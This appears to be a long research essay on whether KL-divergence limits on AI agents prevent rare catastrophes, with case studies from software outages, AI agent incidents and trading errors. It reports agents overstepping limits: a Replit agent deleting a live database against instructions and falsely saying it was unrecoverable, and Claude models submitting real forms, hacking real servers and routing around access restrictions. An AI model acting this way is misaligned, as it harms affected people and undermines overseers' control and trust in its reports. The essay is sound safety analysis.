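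The researchers acknowledge that the experiment is only partial evidence for Theorem 1. It shows an agent steering an imitator into a simple pattern that people would hardly ever follow, while staying close to the imitator by the chosen measure. It doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, since silence would be a simple pattern whatever the reward. The failure was also harmless, since at worst the teacher seems condescending. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn nearly as much reward as the others, so the results describe agents that optimised successfully.

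### Totals and averages

Retraining the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets halved the average divergence per token. The teacher's share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the lower average might be expected to make it behave more like Mixtral. Switching to empty replies uses up divergence only once, and a longer conversation leaves more time after the switch.

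A per-token average can therefore look reassuring even when the policy has changed completely. Making a one-in-a-trillion act certain adds 27.6 nats of KL divergence, which is less than 0.003 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. A developer who allows an average of 0.01 nats per token has allowed 100 nats over the same 10,000 tokens, and the agent can use all of them at one point in the task. As in the insulin simulator, limiting the total over the whole task is safer, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends that practitioners think in terms of that total.

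### Would another distance do better?

Total variation distance does worse, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted people. Theorem 2 shows that under a total variation limit, the only actions whose probability rises above the reference level are those that maximise expected reward, which may be the ones the developer fears. Moving a unit of probability adds the same amount to the distance wherever it goes, so the agent takes probability from low-reward actions and gives all of it to those with the highest expected reward.

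By Pinsker's inequality, a KL limit of 0.1 nats keeps the total variation distance below about 0.22. But an agent held only to a total variation limit of 0.22 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-trillion harm to 22%, while the KL limit would hold it to about 0.5%.

The researchers' own argument for KL divergence is that an outcome with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under any policy at a finite divergence from that policy. This protection rarely applies to language models because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, they usually give every token some probability, even though the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

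The paper does not analyse likelihood-ratio caps. A cap of ten on whole trajectories would prevent the complete switch in Theorem 1 unless the twins already had at least a tenth of the weight. But it would still allow harm up to ten times as often as the imitation estimates that people do it, and in a new situation that estimate may be far above the true rate.

### An imitator that asks for help

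The proposed remedy changes the reference policy instead of the distance. The new reference policy, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), is an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of every action. It weights its models of the person by how plausible they are given the data, ranks them by weight, and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives.

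Suppose three models of a courier remain, and they assign probabilities of 0, 0.1% and 2% to driving through a red light. The cautious imitator drives through with probability 0, stops with probability 98%, and asks the courier to decide with probability 2%.

If the true model of the person is among those kept, the cautious probability of an action is never higher than the true one. The ratio of the agent's probability to the cautious probability is then at least as large as its ratio to the true probability, and so

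KL(agent‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖people)

If the agent stays within a given budget relative to the cautious imitator, it also stays within that budget relative to the people. The true model always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the model's initial weight. If that weight was one in a million and the developer wants 99% confidence, α has to be below one in a hundred million. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

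Even a perfect version would only restore the guarantee that a KL limit gives when people themselves are the reference, and that guarantee is still weak against rare harms.

The cautious imitator also needs someone available to answer its questions, but the number of questions grows no faster than the two-thirds power of time, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite even over infinite time. If the period is 1,000 times as long, the ceiling on questions is only 100 times as high. The 2021 paper tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent picks restaurant features for three fussy clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with 531,441 possible models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which brought a request, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.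 However, the true model was in the set by construction, and nobody can list the possible models of a human writer in this way.

For that reason, the remedy has not been tested on language models. Nobody knows a practical way to approximate it at that scale. A group of separately trained models might be a step towards an approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend such a group where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

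They also accept that staying close to people limits what a superhuman system can achieve. In a forum discussion of *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, one commenter thought the plan works "right up until" someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that rewards are also hard to extrapolate to new situations, so imitation may be no more limited than reinforcement learning. The first disagreed, because people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. That seems right for goals whose success is easy to check, but recognising success offers no protection if the steps themselves cause harm.

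### Other ways to be cautious

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) later put the caution in the reward model, training it to underrate answers whose quality is uncertain. Policies trained on this reward performed better without a KL penalty than with one, although they ended up at a large KL divergence from the starting model. Staying close to the starting model is thus not essential for good results on ordinary tasks, but the paper did not test for rare catastrophes.

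*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that developers can already run. The method draws an answer from one of several models, chosen at random, and computes the answer's probability under each model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it declines to answer. Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If all three give an answer the same probability, the method always accepts it. If one gives it 0.3% and the others 0.001%, the method accepts it with a probability of about 1%. The probability that the method gives a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, and developers don't need to know which models those are.

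This works like a likelihood-ratio cap whose reference is whatever the models agree on. It requires several safe models that overlap, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the method mostly gives no answer. It would not necessarily have stopped the silent teacher, because models that learned from similar text may all assign high probability to a silence continuing.

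Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the distance limit altogether and turn the predictor's open-mindedness to advantage. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is very large. When something simple and unprecedented happens, it can't rule out that −L will follow for ever. If it gives this a probability p, the best value it can expect is

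1 − (L + 1)p

Once the agent's expected value falls to −1, a trusted mentor takes over. With L at 999,999, a one-in-500,000 chance of disaster is enough to trigger this. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause a given simple event before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the event's description, so complicated disasters are much harder to exclude. The agent also avoids new things that would be beneficial, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. Like the predictor in Theorem 1, the agent is not computable, and they leave experiments to future work.

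## Software: one-line edits and ordinary commands

The silent teacher did no harm because nothing depended on its conversations. In software, a single line can control what millions of computers do, so software should be the most likely place for distance-based bounds to fail because a small change has large consequences.

### Two deleted lines

In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a free operating system, disabled two lines of OpenSSL, software that many programs relied on for the random numbers they used to make secret keys. The maintainer wanted to stop a debugging tool from warning that OpenSSL used memory before its contents had been set.

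According to the Debian Wiki, the line `MD_Update(&m, buf, j);` appeared in two places in OpenSSL, each time mixing a block of memory into the pool of randomness. Removing it from one place made no real difference, because the block there held only leftover data. The other block held the unpredictable data that was supposed to make each key unique. Without the line there, the only thing that still varied was the process ID, a number between 1 and 32,767 that the operating system gives to each running program.

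On any one type of computer, the generator could therefore produce only 32,767 different streams of random numbers, and so only about that many keys of a given kind. An attacker who tried ten keys a second could try them all in 55 minutes. The fault affected keys for remote logins, web servers and private networks for almost 20 months, until Luciano Bello discovered it and *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008) announced it. Administrators had to install the corrected software and replace every weak key. They also had to replace keys of one common type, DSA, that were made on sound machines but used to sign on affected ones, because each DSA signature needs a new random number, and anyone who can predict that number can work out the key.

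The change did get some review, since the maintainer raised it on an OpenSSL mailing list and nobody objected. According to the wiki, the mistake got through because of a misunderstanding about which list was the right one, followed by misleading answers. Ordinary testing was also unlikely to reveal the fault, because programs still worked and each key looked random on its own. Someone had to compare keys from many machines to see it. If all process IDs were equally likely, a set of 214 keys of the same kind would more likely than not include a duplicate.

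A measure that compares only the text of edits cannot distinguish the harmless deletion from the disastrous one, because the deleted text is the same. A measure based on probability can, if the reference policy models a programmer who knows the code well. Such a programmer might remove the first line, which OpenSSL's own code already discouraged when people used debugging tools of this kind, but would almost never remove the second. However, people also trusted the Debian maintainer, who removed both. If the reference policy models the maintainer's habits, an agent that made the same edit would deviate very little from it.

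### Two routine changes

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on Windows computers, and it frequently sends out updates about new methods of attack. It released one such update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as "part of regular operations". Microsoft later estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

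CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) traces the crash to an update that provided 21 input fields when the software on customers' computers expected 20. When the software tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

The mismatch was months old by then. CrowdStrike had introduced the feature in February, and earlier updates that used it had worked. The Hacker News (2024) explains that the tests and the earlier updates had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning that any value would do, so the software did not need to look the value up. The change that mattered in the July update was a single criterion, the first to require a particular value in that field. None of CrowdStrike's several layers of testing included this case. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows installations were back online, according to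 CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, its chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traces a worldwide failure to a change to one database's permissions. A program regularly queried that database to build a file for detecting automated visitors. The query did not specify which database it meant, so when the new permissions made more tables visible, it returned duplicate entries. The file doubled in size and was sent to every machine in the network (Prince, quoted in Willison, 2025). It now exceeded the size limit of the software that read it, and the software failed. Visitors to Cloudflare's customers got error pages, and InfoQ's *Cloudflare Global Outage Traced to Internal Database Change* (2025) adds that Cloudflare's staff could not get into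 their internal dashboard.

A reviewer probably couldn't have caught this by looking at the change alone. BTW Media points out that an engineer who saw only the new permissions could reasonably have treated them as database administration, and one who saw only the file could have treated it as an internal configuration update. To foresee the outage, someone had to know about all of the permissions, the query and the size limit.

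No limit on distance would have prevented any of these accidents, because trusted people caused them during their usual work. An agent that imitated those people perfectly, at a KL divergence of zero, would cause such accidents at the same rate per change. It might well cause more in total because it can work faster, and a hundred times as many changes would lead to about a hundred times as many outages. The accidents are therefore evidence that the base rate of harm in software is above zero, but not that a small departure from trusted behaviour can raise it steeply.

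Much of the damage in the two outages also came from how the changes spread. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the computers that crashed and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A gradual release limits the harm from a bad update regardless of how probable that update was.

### How probable is a one-character mistake?

Suppose a program uses a counter `i` to go through a list of n items, numbered from 0 to n − 1. The loop should continue while `i < n`. If the programmer writes `i <= n` instead, the program tries to read one item too many, which is called an off-by-one error. CrowdStrike's software failed in a similar way when it tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20.

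The two versions differ by one character, so they are very similar on the surface. Their distance in probability depends on how often a careful programmer would write the wrong one. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Edit | Characters changed | Chance that a careful programmer makes it | Nats needed to make it certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<=` instead of `<`, where the instructions are unclear about the last item | 1 | 20% | 1.6 |
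| `<=` instead of `<`, in an ordinary loop | 1 | 1% | 4.6 |
| `-` instead of `+`, in the code that adds up a shopper's bill | 1 | One in a million | 13.8 |
| A correct rewrite of the loop in another style | 40 | 10% | 2.3 |

The mistake in the shopper's bill is so rare because the first test would reveal it. The rewrite changes forty times as much text as any of the mistakes, but it needs fewer nats than two of them and does no harm. So the number of characters changed is a poor guide to both distance in probability and danger.

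The second row is the most worrying for a distance-based bound. Suppose a large program contains 500 ordinary loops, and the careful programmer gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. A finished program has five mistakes on average. Most do little harm, but a mistake in one particular loop causes a disaster, so the finished program is disastrous 1% of the time.

An agent could make the mistake in the critical loop every time and write everything else as the programmer would, with a total divergence of 4.6 nats. If it also got the other 499 loops right every time, the divergence would rise by another 5.0 nats, and each of its programs would contain one mistake instead of five. A manager who judged programmers by how many mistakes they made would prefer the agent, even though every one of its programs would lead to disaster.

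A total limit of 1 nat would still let the agent cause the disaster in about 36% of programs. A likelihood-ratio cap of 2 on the whole program would lower that share to 2%. These figures are high because careful people make off-by-one errors fairly often. People have also planted small harmful edits, and those that resemble common mistakes are hard to tell from accidents.

As in the earlier example of the 1,000 decisions, the agent has to know which loop is critical. If it picked one loop at random in each program and got it wrong, it would cause the disaster in only about 1.2% of programs.

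### What accidents cannot show

The Debian, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare incidents show that small edits can have very large effects, but not that an optimiser would find and use such edits.

These three cases are famous because they went wrong. Programmers make vast numbers of small changes that harm nobody, and companies don't publish investigations of those. We can therefore learn very little from the three accidents about what share of small edits is dangerous, and that share largely determines how hard the dangerous ones are to find.

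None of the people involved knew that their change was dangerous. To cause the Cloudflare outage deliberately, an agent would have had to predict what the company worked out only afterwards. This may be easier for a system that can read all of a company's code than it was for an engineer who saw one part of it, but we can't tell from accidents whether it would be.

For a reinforcement learning agent to choose the harmful edit, the edit also has to raise the proxy reward. The edits behind the two outages probably would not have, since hardly any sensible score goes up when computers crash. But if an agent had been rewarded for the number of warnings removed, disabling both lines in the Debian case would have earned the full reward, and the weak keys would not have reduced it. The agent would not have needed to seek harm or even to know about it. This makes the Debian case the most relevant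 of the three to optimised systems, although a person made the edit.

### An agent deletes a database

AI agents that run commands provide more direct evidence. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent made by the software company Replit. Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to change nothing. The agent then told him that the data could not be recovered, which was false. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones.

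Most of the public evidence consists of Lemkin's posts and the company's response. The agent's own explanation, that it had panicked, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of an action without any record of what led to it.

The command was probably unremarkable. Developers routinely fill test databases with made-up records, then delete them and start again. The command that deletes a test database can be identical to the one that deletes a company's records, except for the database's name. In some systems even the name is the same, and a separate setting determines which database the command reaches.

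A distance measure can reflect this difference if the situation includes the setting. Suppose, using invented figures, that careful developers clear a practice database in 5% of their working sessions and delete a live one against instructions in one session in a million. An agent that always deletes the live database is then 13.8 nats from their policy. But a model trained to imitate those developers may not learn how much the setting matters, even from thousands of deletions. If it assigns a probability of one in a thousand to deleting the live database, the agent is only 6.9 nats from the imitation. A safeguard that pauses any command that is hard to undo would not depend on either estimate.

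### The same action in a test and on a live system

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a website that collects information for the Philadelphia police about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might know something about one of the cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The same keystrokes would have affected nobody on a practice copy of the site, but on the real one they could have wasted detectives' time or misled a grieving family. The tip was marked as spam, and the website never forwarded it to the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later.

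The false tip is one of the cases behind Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report covers four kinds of action: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to evade a web-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

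Some of the forms went to government websites. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a State Department official as saying that a model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through the department's public form. The department processed none of them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that practice environments had failed to load beforehand. If so, the agent did on the real site roughly what it was supposed to do on an imitation. Fortune also describes forms that a model submitted on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. In such a task, proper and improper conduct may differ only by the final click.

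Suppose an agent submits a practice form in 60% of its test runs, which harms nobody. The developer then connects the same agent to the live site, where each submission does harm, and the agent can't tell the difference. Its policy hasn't changed, so its KL divergence from the tested policy is zero, its likelihood ratios are all 1, and a penalty on distance has no effect. But the rate of harm rises from 0% to 60%.

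The data-processing inequality doesn't apply here because the two sites respond differently to the same policy. The developer mistakenly uses the test site's base rate of harm, which was zero, for the live site. With a cap of ten, the bound on harm is then ten times zero, which would seem to guarantee perfect safety. To get a meaningful guarantee, the developer has to know how often the reference policy does harm on the live site.

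If the agent can tell the test from the live site, the live site is a new situation, and the developer may have no record of what the trusted policy does there. An agent could match that policy perfectly in every test and behave quite differently after release.

Anthropic had more serious incidents earlier in the year that also involved confusion between a test and reality. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models were supposed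 to attack computers, so limiting how far their actions could differ from normal conduct in such tests would have done little to prevent the break-ins. One may still expect a careful agent to stop when a target appears to be real.

The estimated base rate for such incidents depends heavily on which transcripts one counts. Anthropic found three of the four incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as bad, which makes four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, largely because it includes many runs with little or no opportunity to break into anything. A likelihood-ratio cap of 100 would allow a break-in in 0.2% of runs using the first rate, but in less than one in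 a million using the second. For an agent that will have internet access, the first rate is clearly the better starting point.

Even this rough calculation isn't possible for the October report, because it gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. The report also doesn't show whether a distance limit would have stopped the models, since that depends on how probable each action was under some trusted policy. The limit might have allowed a shortened link, which is an ordinary thing to use, but running commands on someone else's server is much less ordinary.

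Unlike the accidents, however, the report gives some evidence about whether agents look for ways round an obstacle. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The models had a reason to find the software flaw and the unpaid route to the data, because both helped them finish their work. They were apparently not trying to do damage, and they did little. This is fairly good evidence that agents will search for small actions that get them past a barrier, but much weaker evidence that they will find the rare small action that causes a catastrophe.

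Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm new monitoring tools reliably catch these actions. According to Rijo, the company says the new tools blocked every case in the report.

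## Trading orders that went wrong

The losses from trading accidents can be measured exactly in money, and regulators and courts have reconstructed some of these accidents almost second by second. In each of the three cases below, a firm sent orders it did not intend to send. The records also show how well the firms' safety limits worked. Most of these were consequence measures, which limit effects such as money spent or shares sold, rather than distance from usual behaviour.

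### A price typed as a quantity

On 8 December 2005 the recruitment company J-Com began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. An employee of the broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for a client at ¥610,000, but offered 610,000 shares at ¥1 each. J-Com had issued only 14,500 shares, so the order was for 42 times as many as existed.

In *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*, Sumida translates the Tokyo High Court's account of what happened next. The terminal warned that the price was outside the permitted range, and the employee pressed Enter twice to ignore the warning. Mizuho had no limit on the number of shares in an order, and nobody else had to approve an order that set off a warning. A colleague tried to cancel the order 85 seconds after it was placed, but an undiscovered bug in the exchange's system blocked the cancellation.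 Mizuho tried five more times. Within six minutes of the mistake, it had sold 43,535 shares, three times as many as existed. It finally placed buy orders against its own offer and finished eight seconds before the exchange telephoned to say it would halt trading.

The bug affected orders repriced by one of the exchange's own safety limits. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Concerning The Stock/Convertible Bond Trading System Irregularity* (2005) explains that the day's prices had to stay within ¥100,000 of J-Com's first trade, at ¥672,000. The system therefore treated the offer at ¥1 as an offer at ¥572,000. This greatly reduced the damage, because nobody could buy the shares for ¥1. But the system could not cancel a repriced order while there were still buyers to match with it.

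Mizuho lost about ¥40 billion. The court ordered the Tokyo Stock Exchange to pay it ¥10.7 billion for failing to halt trading by 9:35, about seven minutes after Mizuho's order, and put 30% of the blame on Mizuho. Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015) records that the award became final when the Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals. The exchange also fined Mizuho ¥10 million, the financial regulator ordered it to improve its controls, and its president lost half his pay for three months.

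A limit on the value of each order could easily have missed this mistake. If the system calculates value as price times quantity, the intended order and the mistaken one both come to ¥610,000. At the market price of ¥672,000, the shares on offer were worth about ¥410 billion. Mizuho Financial Group's *Improvement Measures to Prevent the Placement of Erroneous Orders* (2006) promised new limits on both the value of an order and the number of shares, including one based on the total number of shares issued.

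### Four million ordinary trades

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it began installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, attributes the trading failure that followed to a technician who did not install the code on one server.

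The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but never deleted it, so on the eighth server the switch still turned it on. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made it stop, and had not retested the function.

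On 1 August 2012, the faulty code received 212 small customer orders. It made 4 million trades in 397 million shares over about 45 minutes. The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, but there were about 19,000 of them for each customer order. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Several controls might have prevented or limited this. Knight capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not cover these orders because they arrived before the market opened. The account where the unexplained shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The main risk monitor depended on people watching it, did not show them the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem,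 staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on the old function there too.

The SEC (2013) settled the case for $12 million, a small sum next to the trading loss.

### A basket worth $444 billion

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen accepted either an amount of money or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

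The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how an unlucky coincidence misled a trader who was checking the value of a basket. The field the trader checked was supposed to multiply the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, and the trader saw the expected number. Other fields showed the correct value.

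The system then displayed 711 warnings in a window with room for 18. Some came from hard limits, which a trader cannot override, but most came from soft ones. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down, then accepted a final confirmation that showed the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion. The amounts in the table are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
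|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits on individual stocks cancelled some | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm did not accept some | 7 | $7 billion |
| Further controls suspended some after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares after 14 minutes, when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled everything. In the first five minutes, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close. One monitoring team was covering for absent colleagues and failed to act on 284 alerts about very large orders. Another team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

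Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large banks and investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls. A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but its London desk had none.

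### How unusual were the orders?

The mistaken Mizuho and Citigroup orders looked similar to the intended ones. The trader in London typed the right number in the wrong box, and even the field used as a check showed the right digits. But both orders were extremely improbable. If the logarithm of a desk's basket size follows a bell curve centred on $58 million, with one standard deviation corresponding to a factor of three, a basket nearly 7,700 times that size is 8.1 standard deviations above the centre. The desk would place one that large about once in 5 × 10^15 orders, so an agent would need about 36 nats to make it certain.

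That calculation uses a reference policy based on the orders traders mean to place. A policy fitted to the orders they type would also include their mistakes. If traders use the wrong box once in a million orders, the same agent needs only 13.8 nats. A check that flags anything rarer than one in 100,000 would still catch the order, but a KL limit of 1 nat would let the agent place it about 9.5% of the time.

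Knight is different because a trade of 100 shares is ordinary, so a check that looked at each order separately would probably have found nothing wrong. But the orders were very unusual in context, since a working router doesn't keep buying for a customer who already has all the shares they ordered. If a working router made this mistake once in a million times, each extra order would add 13.8 nats. At about 1,500 trades a second, Knight's router would have used up any sensible budget for the whole trajectory almost at once.

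The distance measure would need data on which customer orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had that data but did not send it to the router. As with the insulin doses, the result depends on whether the measure covers the whole sequence, though here each extra order was also a large departure by itself.

All three firms lost money almost immediately, so none of the accidents is a good example of what an optimiser would do. A harder case for distance-based bounds is an agent that makes money on most days and very rarely suffers an enormous loss. The records used to train it might not contain any such loss. The harm it could do within a given distance depends partly on how common extreme market movements are.

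### The tail of market returns

In the best-known study of the question, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues, in *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, analysed about 40 million five-minute price changes in the 1,000 largest US companies during 1994 and 1995. They measured each change in standard deviations for that company. Between 2 and 100 standard deviations, the probability of a change larger than x fell roughly as

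P(change > x) ∝ x^−3

The fitted exponents were 3.1 for rises and 2.84 for falls. With an exponent of 3, a change of more than 10 standard deviations is 125 times rarer than one of more than 2. Under a bell curve, it would be about 3 × 10^21 times rarer.

The exponent determines which averages are finite. If P(change > x) falls as x^−3, the probability density falls as x^−4, so the tail's contribution to the average of x^k is proportional to

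∫ x^k × x^−4 dx

This is finite only if k is below 3. The variance is therefore finite, because it needs only k = 2, but the average of e^(ax) is infinite for every a above zero. The damage at the chemical plant had the same tail, so a chi-squared limit bounds the expected loss here too, but a KL limit does not.

The failure of the KL limit depends on assumptions that don't always hold in finance, including that losses can be arbitrarily large. Someone who buys $100 million of shares with their own money can lose at most $100 million, so by Pinsker's inequality a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise their expected loss by at most $10 million. But someone who sells borrowed shares has to buy them back later, and there is no limit to how high the price could rise before then.

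The theorem also assumes that the agent can make extreme losses more probable. A small trader can't cause a market crash, but can choose whether to hold a risky position during one. If the reference policy holds that position on one day in a hundred, an agent that takes positions of the same size can raise expected crash losses at most a hundredfold, even if it foresees every crash. The power law for market moves does not imply this limit by itself. An agent that can place much larger orders, or move prices as Knight did, is more dangerous, but we can't work out how large its losses would be from a power law fitted to the market's past.

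Estimates of the exponent vary. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) gets 2.69 from the 50 largest daily losses on the S&P 500 index and 2.85 from the 500 largest. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) finds about 3 for the same index and reports that the law seems to hold for returns over periods from 15 seconds to a few days. A survey in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives a range from 2 to 5 and warns that estimates are imprecise because returns are not independent. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) argues that the exponents vary too much between markets and periods for the pattern to count as a law.

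Researchers also disagree about whether a power law is the right curve. *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (Boor, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a curve that describes small and large changes together, using data on cryptocurrencies and on US and Brazilian shares. The power law generally fitted the extremes better, but the other curve also becomes a power law far from the centre. Returns measured over longer periods look more like a bell curve. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) reviews alternatives in which the tail falls exponentially, or as a "stretched" exponential that falls more slowly.

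Most of these disagreements don't affect the choice between the two limits, because stretched exponentials and power laws with an exponent above 2 all have finite variance and infinite exponential averages. The chi-squared limit would also fail if the exponent were 2 or less, but most estimates are higher.

The chi-squared bound is also hard to apply in practice because it uses the standard deviation, which is difficult to estimate when the tail is this heavy. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. If the usual standard deviation is 1% a day, that one day adds as much to the sum of squared daily returns as two ordinary years of trading. A developer whose records miss such a day will set the limit too loosely.

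The exponent also has no agreed explanation. According to one theory, the tail of trade sizes has an exponent of 1.5 and a trade moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size, so the exponent for price changes is 1.5 divided by ½, or 3. But Farmer and Lillo found in *On the origin of power law tails in price fluctuations* that prices in London and New York respond more weakly to large trades than this, and that trade sizes in London's electronic market do not follow a power law. Without a well-supported explanation, it is risky to assume that the same curve continues beyond the largest changes on record.

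### Limits in money and order size

The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, avoids the need to estimate these tails. According to the SEC's order against Knight, brokers with direct access to exchanges must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that appear to be duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether in a single order or across several in a short time. The chief executive must certify the controls every year.

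The UK has similar requirements. The FCA's rule MAR 7A.3.2 requires effective controls against sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market, and the PRA's Algorithmic Trading rules require suitable trading limits and full testing. These rules apply to an order however probable it was under past behaviour, so a firm doesn't need a reference policy or a base rate of harm to follow them. Existing limits can therefore stop kinds of mistakes that haven't happened before.

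But the limit has to apply to the right quantity. The table shows how three kinds of limit would have worked in the three cases, if the firm had set them sensibly and made them impossible to override.

| Limit | Mizuho | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value of each order | Stops it | Misses it, because each order was small | Stops part of the basket |
| Number of shares in each order, compared with shares issued or usual daily trading | Stops it | Misses it | Stops it |
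| Total value of all related orders | Stops it | Stops it early | Stops it |

Neither rule sets an exact level for the limits. Citigroup allowed up to $2 billion in each stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without breaking that limit. After the accident, Citigroup cut the per-stock limit to $250 million, which would still allow about $87 billion for the same basket. The new $4 billion limit on the whole basket is much more useful.

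Limits can also become too loose over time. Citigroup's algorithm suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the accident two years later.

A limit also has to be applied after the last program that can create or change an order. Knight checked orders before they reached its router, but the router turned 212 acceptable orders into millions of bad ones, and Knight had no adequate check on the router's output. The SEC's rule had already applied to Knight for about a year, and this was the SEC's first case under it. The PRA's case against Citigroup was also its first under its trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

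Missing data can disable a limit. Citigroup had a soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket, but without a price feed the system could not calculate the basket's value. It displayed a message about this and let the trader continue. Blocking any order whose value is unknown would be safer, but it would also stop some legitimate trades whenever a feed failed.

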